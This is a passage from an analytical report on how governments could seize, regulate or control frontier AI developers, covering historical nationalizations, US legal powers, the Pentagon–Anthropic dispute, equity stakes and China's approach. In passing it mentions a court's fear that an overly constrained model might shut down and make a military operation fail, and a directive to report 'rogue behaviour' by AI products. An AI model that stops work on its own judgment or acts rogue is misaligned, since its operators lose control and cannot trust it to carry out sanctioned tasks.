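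He also told Parliament that an independent valuer would decide the compensation, which "could be nil". Jingye says it has put more than £1.2 billion into the company (Kirka, 2026, *‘British Steel now belongs to the British people’*). In June it opened consultations under an investment treaty, and in late August it complained that it still had no substantive answer (SteelOrbis, *Jingye renews compensation demand following UK nationalization of British Steel*). The government's rescue money is legally a loan that British Steel owes the state. If the valuer deducts that debt, Jingye can claim less.

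In September ministers began planning to buy a second steelmaker, Speciality Steel UK, after rejecting the preferred bidder (Young 2026, *Government plans to nationalise Speciality Steel UK after bid rejected*).

### Which takeovers lasted

| Takeover | Instrument | How long it lasted | Did the owners get the business back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US railways, 1917 | Presidential order under a 1916 law | 26 months | Yes, with tighter regulation |
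| US telephone and telegraph, 1918 | Presidential order under a new law | 12 months | Yes |
| Montgomery Ward, 1944 | Presidential order | 10 months | Yes |
| American Marconi, 1919 | Navy pressure | Permanent | No, though shareholders got RCA stock |
| US fissile material, 1946 | Act of Congress | 18 years for civilian fuel | There were almost no private owners |
| British coal, 1947 | Act of Parliament | Almost 48 years | No |
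| British steel, 1951 | Act of Parliament | Most resold by 1963 | Investors could buy it back |
| British steel, 1967 | Act of Parliament | 21 years | Investors could buy it back |
| French industry and banks, 1982 | Act of Parliament | Under 5 years for the first resold | Investors could buy it back |
| Nexperia, 2025 | Ministerial order, then a court ruling | 50 days for the order; the ruling still stands | Not by November 2026 |
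| British Steel, 2025 | Emergency Act, then a nationalization Act | Still in state hands | No |

The American wartime seizures all ended within about two years. The government ran the businesses but the owners kept their title, so it could end a seizure by withdrawing. When a state had bought the shares, private investors could recover the business only if a later government chose to sell, which took from two years to almost half a century. By then the old owners had no special claim to the business.

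A temporary takeover is harder to end when the company is failing. The Dutch minister could withdraw because Nexperia had customers and could fund itself. Britain could not return British Steel to its owner without letting the furnaces close, and control led to full ownership within 15 months. An AI developer that still had its revenue would be easier to return than one that could no longer afford chips.

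Several of these companies were thriving and did not want to be taken over. Montgomery Ward got its business back within a year. The profitable British steelmakers nationalized in 1951 and the healthier French groups nationalized in 1982 lost theirs for longer, but in both countries a party had campaigned on public ownership, and the state took many companies at once and paid for them. American Marconi also had a sound business, but the government wanted its technology out of foreign hands, and another private company ended up with it.

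None of these governments permanently took a single thriving, domestically owned company to get its technology, which is what seizing a frontier AI developer would amount to. Strong courts and organised owners may explain why, or perhaps no private company has yet had a technology that a government wanted badly enough. These are well-known cases, not a full count like Kobrin's for developing countries, so they are weak evidence of how likely a takeover is.

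### The atomic precedent

The history of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is weaker evidence than it seems that governments will take over AI. People who expect a takeover often point to the atomic bomb as proof that no state leaves a decisive technology in private hands for long.

The US government paid for the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built it, cost about $2 billion, and the government owned the main plants. The chemical company DuPont built the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and gave up any patents. When Congress declared a state monopoly in 1946, the government was therefore mostly keeping what it already owned. One of the few private claims came from the physicist Enrico Fermi and his Italian colleagues, who had patented a way of slowing neutrons that most reactors depend on. The government settled with them in 1953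 for $300,000. Private investors have paid for most of what the frontier AI developers own, so a government that wanted a similar monopoly would first have to take private property.

Other military technologies of the same period stayed private. Congress refused to give the Navy a monopoly on radio even though the Navy already held the stations. In aviation, a dispute over the Wright brothers' and Glenn Curtiss's patents was delaying aircraft production in 1917, and Congress set aside $1 million to buy or condemn the patents. Under that pressure, the manufacturers formed a patent pool instead. Each member paid $200 per aircraft, most of which went to the two main patent holders until each had received $2 million. The holders could no longer shut out rivals, but they kept their companies.

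The atomic monopoly also shrank once companies could make money from civilian uses. Private companies were allowed to own reactors eight years into the monopoly and fuel after 18 years. In 1998 the government even sold its uranium-enrichment business for about $1.9 billion.

Although the 1946 Act is a poor precedent for seizing a company, it is a good one for banning private development. Congress kept the bomb itself out of private hands, a decision it has never reconsidered, and also barred anyone from later entering the field with their own money. Such a ban was politically easy in 1946, when no atomic industry had shareholders, customers or a large staff to object.

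The 1954 compromise was possible because reactor fuel has too low a concentration of uranium-235 to make a bomb, so Congress could license private reactors while keeping weapons under government control. An AI model has no such dividing line, because the same weights that help a bank repair its software can help an intruder break into it. A government that wanted to take over only the dangerous uses would have to take the whole model, or leave it with the developer and control who may use it and for what.

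## What legal powers does the US government have over an AI developer?

An American president can cut off an AI model's foreign users within hours, but would probably need a new law to take over the model's developer. The need for a law comes from a Supreme Court ruling on steel mills during the Korean War.

### Truman and the steel mills

In early 1952 the steelworkers' union and the steel companies could not agree on wages, and the union called a strike for 9 April. President Truman feared that the army in Korea would run short of weapons, so a few hours before the strike he ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. Truman reported this to Congress the next morning, and Congress did nothing.

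Truman could instead have used the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 to send the workers back for eighty days and keep the mills open, according to the educational site Teaching American History. But Congress had passed that law over his veto, and unions saw it as hostile.

The steel companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No act authorised the seizure, and Congress had rejected such a power in 1947. The president's command of the armed forces did not allow him to take private property at home to keep factories running. The government gave back the mills 55 days after taking them.

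Later courts have relied more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who judged a president's power by what Congress had done. A president is strongest when acting with Congress's express or implied approval. If Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends on the circumstances. A president is weakest when acting against Congress's express or implied will. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had passed three laws on such situations and Truman had followed none of them. One was the Defense Production Act, whose procedure the government's lawyers considered too cumbersome for the crisis.

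Suppose a president ordered officials to take over OpenAI because its newest model could break into banks. No law clearly authorises that, so the government would have to argue that Congress had been silent. OpenAI would reply that Congress once allowed presidents to requisition property under the Defense Production Act, but let that power lapse in 1953. A court could easily read the lapse as a refusal, which would put the order in the category where, under Jackson's framework, presidential power is weakest.

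The government would still have some arguments. The three dissenters in 1952 pointed out that earlier presidents had seized property without a statute, as Roosevelt did with a California aircraft factory six months before Pearl Harbor. Jackson himself would give presidents wide latitude to use force against foreign enemies, though not in a labor dispute. A president who seized a model because foreign spies were about to steal it could argue that the seizure was a defense against a foreign enemy.

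The Selective Service Act of 1948, which mainly concerns the military draft, is one surviving law that allows a seizure. It lets the president order goods that Congress has approved exclusively for the armed forces. If a plant's owner refuses the order, the president can take over the plant but must pay for it. Congress had weapons factories in mind, and the wording is a poor fit for a chatbot with millions of civilian users. A developer that refused to deliver a version made only for the military would be at greater risk of seizure.

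### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally gave the president seven sets of powers. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including price controls and requisition. The president can still prioritize government orders, support production with loans and purchases, and demand information from companies.

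*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two parts of the Act's power over orders. The government can clearly require a developer to answer the Pentagon's requests before those of other customers. The president can also make a company accept a contract, and can "allocate" its services on whatever conditions national defence requires. This second part is largely untested, because presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

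If the military wanted a model without the developer's ban on autonomous weapons, officials would say they were buying the same model on different terms. The developer would say it sells no such product, and regulations under the Defense Production Act normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording on allocation somewhat favours the government.

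An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. It might also violate the First Amendment if courts treat training choices as speech. In 2016 a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone. The government relied on a vaguer law in that case, so its position would be stronger under the Defense Production Act.

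Refusing an order is a crime. A developer would therefore probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which courts can sometimes do within days. Rozenshtein notes that the government may not need to win in court if the threat alone changes what the company does.

The government has a stronger legal basis for demanding information. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act for this purpose and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports. In October 2026 President Trump's AI task force told companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The Act's information power could support the duty to report, but not the duty to fix.

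Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act through a series of short extensions. Most of the Act's powers lapsed in October 2025. A November law revived them until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and the annual defence bill then moved the date to 30 September. The American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* describes the next extension, to 11 December 2026.

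The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031, but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but by August the Senate had no matching bill. The limit on priority orders would do little to restrain a determined president, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves. None of the bill's main changes would restore the power to requisition property.

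### Export controls

The Commerce Department can tell a single company by private letter that it now needs a licence to export something, without publishing a rule or consulting anyone first. The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's two strongest models offline was such a letter.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds cited in the letter. Congress lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence where goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Concern about Chinese military intelligence is an odd reason to cut off every foreign national, and Mayer Brown calls the order's reach unprecedented.

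The order also treated a model's use from abroad as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely reply that answering foreign rivals' questions gives the technology away, because they can train a copy of the model on its answers. But a foreign national in the United States can legally receive a finished program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the secret source code from it. If that possibility does not make the program an export, being able to copy a model from its answers probably does not make access to the model an export either.

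An order confined to the weights would be much more likely to survive a court challenge, because the weights are the technology itself. As Rozenshtein points out, it would hardly affect customers, who never receive the weights. It would mainly keep the developer's foreign staff from accessing the weights.

On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued over that month's order, and the department ended it a week later. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the law under which courts normally review agencies, so a challenger has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Still, judges do not accept every appeal to national security. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports a ruling that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a security risk in retaliation for its public criticism.

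### Emergency powers and secrecy orders

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The president can then freeze property and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. These powers cover much of the business of a developer with foreign investors, customers and suppliers. But a freeze does not transfer ownership, and the Act permits confiscation only from foreigners involved in attacks or hostilities against the United States.

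The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is a weaker basis than export law for cutting off users, according to the Harvard Law Review, because it exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The Supreme Court also showed in early 2026 that it will enforce the Act's limits, when it struck down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

Secrecy orders have limited relevance to AI because they normally follow a patent application, and developers rely on trade secrecy instead. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can forbid an inventor from publishing or discussing an invention if a defence agency thinks disclosure would harm national security. An order lasts a year, and the office can renew it indefinitely. Inventors who disobey can go to prison, and those who lose money can claim compensation. About 6,000 orders were in force in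 the early 2020s. The law on nuclear weapons goes further and treats design information as secret whoever produces it, but no similar law covers AI.

### Could a developer leave the country?

A developer that feared seizure might try to move abroad. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argues that a president could stop the move far more easily than nationalize the company. To escape American control, the developer would have to move its chips, staff, money and weights. Export controls would stop the chips, and the emergency powers Act would stop the money and the weights. Neither needs a vote in Congress, but a seizure normally does.

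The argument is strongest for chips. Export rules clearly cover them, and a company that ships its own chips abroad is exporting them even if it sells nothing. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier developer would need millions. The developer could not easily buy new chips abroad, because the US government can threaten chip manufacturers with the loss of American equipment and software.

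Staff are harder to stop, because export rules can forbid researchers to share controlled technology abroad, but officials would struggle to police what people remember. Redwood Research doubts that memory would be enough to compete with the developers that stayed, though this is less certain than the point about chips. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and reached the frontier within a few years, although they used American cloud computing and mostly American money.

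Redwood Research does not mention that the president can also block a foreign purchase of an American company, under a part of the Defense Production Act that never expires. A developer therefore could not simply sell itself to a friendly owner in Europe. The contrast between these powers and seizure is a little less sharp than it seems, because Congress has already authorized seizure in one narrow case, through the Selective Service Act.

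Redwood Research's conclusion is sound overall, and it implies that developers have a weaker position in any negotiation. Before it sank its money into a mine, Vernon's mining company could threaten to leave. A presidential order can take that threat away from a frontier developer long before anyone proposes to nationalize it.

### When the government must pay

Whether the government owes a developer anything for a measure short of seizure depends partly on what officials have promised.

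In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, Monsanto, a chemical company, had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its safety research before it could sell pesticides. The agency used the research to assess rivals' products and wanted to publish some of it. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed secrecy for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so the Supreme Court held that using or publishing such data submitted in those years was a taking. From 1978, the law warned companies that the agency would use and publish their data. Because Monsanto submitted research after that warning in order to sell its products, the government owed it nothing for using or publishing that research. The Court also refused to stop the agency in advance, because Monsanto could sue for money afterwards.

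A developer that lets officials examine a model under a promise of secrecy is in the position Monsanto was in before 1978. If the officials then ran the model for their own purposes or gave its weights to a competitor, the developer could claim compensation. Congress could avoid such claims for future models by requiring developers to deposit the weights and stating from the start how the government would use them.

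Such a law would meet two objections. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government must pay raisin growers for the part of their crop that it made them give up. The government could not treat the right to sell food as a benefit it granted in exchange for those raisins. The Court distinguished Monsanto's case by saying that "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A model that finds security holes is closer to the pesticide. But cigarettes are dangerous too, and in 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies reveal their ingredients for possible publication.

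Banning an activity usually costs the government less than taking it over. In 1942 Washington ordered most gold mines to close so that miners would move to metals needed for the war. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the government owed the owners nothing because it had not occupied or used the mines. But when the government seized coal mines to prevent a strike, the Court made it pay one operator for losses during the months of government control, in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951).

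The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would work like the order to the gold mines. It would outlaw AI systems far more capable than humans and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and it would pause advanced development. Developers would probably get no payment for models they had not yet trained.

AI companies would have a better claim to compensation if a ban destroyed the value of models they were already selling. Courts would weigh the size of the loss, what the owners could reasonably have expected and the nature of the government's action. The government would point out that the companies' own leaders had warned for years that AI might need strict control. Congress could also choose to compensate the companies, which might make the legislation easier to pass.

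### What a president could do alone

| Step | Who can take it | How quickly | Payment to the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand reports and test results | President, while the Defense Production Act is in force | Weeks to months | Unlikely if officials keep them secret |
| Put government work first | President, under the same Act | Days | The normal price of the work |
| Impose new contract terms or retraining | President, but courts might refuse | Days, and a court could suspend it as fast | The contract price |
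| Cut off foreign users | President, on disputed legal grounds | Hours | Probably none |
| Stop chips or weights from leaving | President | Hours | Probably none |
| Freeze property with a foreign interest | President, after declaring an emergency | A day | Probably none |
| Take over the company | Congress, in nearly all cases | About two weeks at the very fastest | Market value |
| Ban private development | Congress | Months or years | Probably none for future models |

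The estimate that Congress could pass a law to take over an AI developer in two weeks comes from the 2008 financial crisis, when Congress created a $700 billion bank rescue fund thirteen days after the Treasury asked for it. The government used the fund to buy shares in banks. Without a similar crisis, such a law would take much longer.

A president might also seize a developer before the courts could rule on the seizure, as Truman did with the steel mills in 1952. The owners got their mills back after 55 days, with little lasting damage. In that time, officials could copy an AI developer's weights and learn much about its methods. A court could order them to return the company and delete the copies, but the officials would still know what they had learned about its methods.

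## Can governments control AI developers without owning them?

Washington can already make an AI developer report on its models, serve the government first or cut off its foreign users, all without buying a share. A government with these powers might have little reason to own the company.

### The case for control without ownership

In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis expected the US government to tighten its control over AI developers step by step as its national security worries grew, and to nationalize a company outright only as a last resort. They called this soft nationalization. They listed thirteen groups of measures, including reporting duties, limits on customers, rules for staff, special taxes and shareholdings, and thought the government would combine whichever ones suited a particular worry.

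The argument depends on the difference between owning a company and controlling it. The US government cares about a few things, such as hacking tools, weapons and what reaches China, and has little wish to run a chatbot business. Ownership would leave it running one anyway, and would also bring lawsuits, a huge bill and a quarrel with an industry whose success American politicians credit to private competition.

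The government buys a company in only one of Cheng and Katzke's three scenarios. That company is a small biotech start-up whose AI can design targeted viruses. It has no large civilian business to disrupt, and its main product is the dangerous technology. OpenAI and Anthropic differ on both counts, and buying Anthropic alone would now cost about $1.6 trillion.

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, would give the state a larger role. In a 2023 Politico essay, he called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety. The companies would stay private, but the government would bring their leaders together to share plans in confidence. It would also build its own highly secure data centres and require companies to train and test the riskiest models there. Hammond's plan would fill a gap in ordinary regulation, which leaves each company to guard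 its own weights.

Other writers see such controls as a step toward ownership. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the government would run some kind of national AI project by 2027 or 2028, though he said it might work through contracts with private companies. On this view, the obstacles that Cheng and Katzke describe apply only in ordinary times, and a government that believed a company was about to build a technology that could decide wars would find the money and pass the law, as Congress did for the banks in 2008.

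Cheng and Katzke partly concede this. They thought politicians might take three to five years to become that alarmed, and that the success or failure of milder controls in the meantime would probably decide whether the process ended in ownership. The events of 2026 are an early test of such controls.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Department of War first tried to use its position as a customer to control Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department's terms of use always banned lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human decision, and mass surveillance of Americans.

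Anthropic had only the contract to enforce these bans. It could not see what the department typed into Claude, and could not change or switch off a copy once it was running on the department's systems.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had never considered. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

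On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency. Or the department might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because it is hard to see why the department would need a product it considered too dangerous to use.

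Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months to do so. If the company did not help during that period, he wrote, he would "use the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply". About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

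The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, who called Anthropic a hostile party that might disable or alter its model during a war. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Michael also said that Anthropic had suggested officers could call the company to ask for an exception to its bans, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, makes a broader case for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that a supplier the military relies on creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over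 lawful uses. This worry is reasonable, but it better explains why the Pentagon might change suppliers than why it would forbid a contractor to use Claude for payroll.

Hegseth relied on two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts, which disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier, but found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The government no longer argued that Anthropic had secret access to its deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than similar AI models.

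The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed "the relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable to fear that an overly constrained model might shut down and make an operation fail, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted a month earlier.

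Together, the two rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it. They do not let the president ban Claude across the government or let Hegseth stop contractors from using it in unrelated work. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided whether to rehear it by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

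The dispute gives mixed support to the case for soft nationalization. The government's purchasing power worked on the industry as a whole. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but OpenAI still took the work, which fits Opp's point that separate companies struggle to withdraw together.

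Purchasing power did not work on Anthropic itself, which kept both bans. The company says the label cost it billions of dollars in business, but its revenue still grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter. A buyer's threat to go elsewhere is weak when one seller has the best product, and the government could not do without Anthropic's technology for long. By April the White House was discussing the company's new Mythos model with Amodei, and, according to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using it.

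The government could escape this dependence by using open-weight models, which anyone can download. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government with the weights controls the capability on its own terms, because no supplier can withdraw it. The paper also claims that open models have caught up with the best closed ones, which was wrong by the end of the year. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated in December that the best open model, which is Chinese, was about three months behind, and the best American one about six. The Pentagon could have full control if it accepted a model that trails the best closed ones.

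The US government was also divided. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). A government that controls a company through purchasing, export rules and secret briefings has several agencies working at cross-purposes. Ownership would not necessarily end these conflicts, but it would settle who is in charge.

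### Inspection before release

Trump's June executive order on early access was gentler than Hegseth's ultimatum, because it lets developers refuse inspection and doesn't require a licence. The same month, a Commerce Department order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5, their developer's two best products, offline within hours. That gave other developers a strong reason to volunteer for inspection.

The restriction on Fable 5 was the most forceful use of state power over an AI developer in 2026, and the Commerce Department did not need to own a share in Anthropic to impose it. But the order was crude, because American customers lost access to the models too, although it was aimed at foreigners. An owner could have told the company to fix a particular fault or turn away particular customers.

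In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton oversees the NSA, which breaks codes and protects government communications. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If the account is right, the government now has much of the licensing power that the June order disclaimed. But VandeHei does not name the models or say how the administration stopped them, so it is unclear how much choice the companies had.

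The NSA's role became clearer in early December. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the agency that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. According to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt the work and leave any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. VandeHei adds that intelligence officials feared China might steal the results.

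OpenAI and Anthropic replied publicly on 5 December with their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption in use, but that these weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop attacks. They did not announce a pause, and VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had stopped.

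The NSA therefore got part of what it wanted by asking. The companies told it about a dangerous discovery before they told the public, though no law clearly required this and a hostile owner might not have done it. The agency still depended on their goodwill and on their ability to protect the results from theft. If Chinese spies stole such work from a private developer, the case for moving it into a government building would become much stronger. Hammond's plan would allow that move without changing who owns the company.

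Some members of Congress already treat government ownership as a possible next step. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit their most advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The department would also have to propose ways for the government to manage AI far more capable than humans if it seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization". The bill had not become law by December 2026. Its sponsors were asking for a contingency plan, not a seizure, but they saw testing as the way a government would learn that a seizure was needed.

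So far, events in 2026 fit Cheng and Katzke's account better than the view that control leads to ownership. Washington used purchasing, export rules, inspection and private requests, and nobody in the administration is known to have tried to take over a developer. The controls became more numerous and intrusive during the year, but both accounts predict that. A serious failure of control, such as a dangerous model that the government could neither stop nor secure, would be a clearer test, but none had happened by December.

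### Does a share buy safety from seizure?

The Trump administration has also taken shares in companies. Its two best-known deals gave it a financial stake in Intel, the chipmaker, and control over some decisions at US Steel. In August 2025 it acquired 9.9 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants that Intel was already due to receive. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Two months earlier, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel, it had obtained a single "golden share", which has no claim on profits but lets the president veto plant closures, a move of the headquarters and several other decisions.

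The proposals for AI developers are mostly about money. On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A few days later he said he would invite 12 to 15 executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". Shortly before Trump's 5 June remarks, Senator Bernie Sanders had argued for the public to own half.

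In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered a 5 per cent stake in itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that all the leading AI companies give the same share to American public funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

| Stake | Size | What the state gets | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Steel, June 2025 | One golden share | Vetoes, but no profits | Completed |
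| Intel, August 2025 | 9.9 per cent | Shares, but little say | Completed |
| Sanders's proposal | 50 per cent | Half the value, and a large say if the shares carry votes | Not law |
| Trump's proposal | Not fixed | Shares that he said "could be given to the American public" | No known stake in a frontier developer |
| OpenAI's offer | 5 per cent | Income, and perhaps some influence | No known transfer |

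OpenAI made its offer to ease political pressure in Washington. Mike Masnick's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (Techdirt, 2026) describes the arrangement as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. Intel's experience suggests that such a payment can work for a while. Two weeks before the Intel deal, Trump called for the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. Afterward, he praised Tan, who kept his job.

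A company can win a president's favour more easily than it can buy protection from seizure. In the earlier worked example, the company makes a profit of 60 a year and the state could gain 220 by seizing it without payment. Suppose the company pays 21 per cent of its profit in tax, the American federal rate. The state would lose those taxes, worth 63, if it seized the company, but would still gain 157. Giving the state a 5 per cent share of the remaining profit, worth about 12, would reduce that gain to 145, which is too small a reduction to deter many governments.

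If a court made the state pay full market value, the stake would make no difference, because the state would lose its dividends by seizing the company but would also have 5 per cent fewer shares to buy. On these figures, a small stake also makes too little difference to matter where courts do not protect owners well.

A government that wants control will also not be satisfied with a stake. Hegseth did not ask Anthropic for a share of its profits, and owning 5 per cent of the company would not have let him use Claude in autonomous weapons. The owners of Chile's largest copper mines sold the state a stake of about half, but Allende still took the rest. His government had no reason to feel bound by its predecessor's bargain.

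A stake might still protect a company politically. If millions of Americans received a yearly payment from AI companies, a president who wrecked those companies would have to explain why the payments had stopped. Those recipients might also object to strict safety rules that could reduce their payments. Nobody can test this yet, because no frontier developer is known to have handed over any shares.

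A golden share would come closer to what a security-minded government wants. It could let the president veto a model's release or a sale to foreign buyers. Investors would keep the profits and most of the company's financial value but lose the final say over its riskiest decisions, which makes this a clear case of soft nationalization.

### How China does it

China has used small shareholdings of this kind for years. In 2021 a state-backed fund paid about 2 million yuan (roughly $300,000) for 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin and is one of China's leading AI developers. The fund appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. In 2023 a fund linked to China's internet regulator took 1 per cent of a subsidiary of Alibaba, another leading developer. The state could get a seat on the ByteDance subsidiary's board so cheaply because it already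 had power over the company through other means.

Permission to operate is the most important of these. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the regulator, and about 300 had registered by the end of 2024. American developers can still, at least formally, decline the early inspection in the June executive order, but a Chinese developer cannot decline review if it wants to launch a public chatbot.

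The Communist Party also has members and committees inside large private companies, and the government influences which chips they buy. In 2025 officials discouraged Chinese technology companies from buying the Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market, partly to help domestic chipmakers such as Huawei. This slowed some companies' access to compute, and an owner who cared only about building the best model would probably have refused to comply.

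Beijing has gone further than Washington in controlling the people who work on AI. Journalists reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid travelling to the United States, and that some staff of the AI company DeepSeek had handed in their passports. A state can use such restrictions to make it difficult for researchers to work for someone else, though it cannot make them work well.

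China also restricts sales of companies and technology to foreign buyers. In 2020, while Washington was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added content-recommendation technology to its list of controlled exports, which gave it a veto over the sale of the app's algorithm. In 2026 it went further with Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders that had agreed to sell itself to Meta for about $2 billion. Although Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore before the deal, Chinese officials reviewed the sale, reportedly stopped two of the founders from leaving China, and then ordered the parties to undo the deal.

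These powers reduce what Beijing would gain from a seizure. It already has most of the control it wants through licences, board seats and travel limits, and a full takeover would sacrifice some of the skill and motivation of private managers. China's government gets a competitive AI industry that follows its political rules, while private investors bear the cost of failed projects. DeepSeek, for example, is funded by the hedge fund that owns it.

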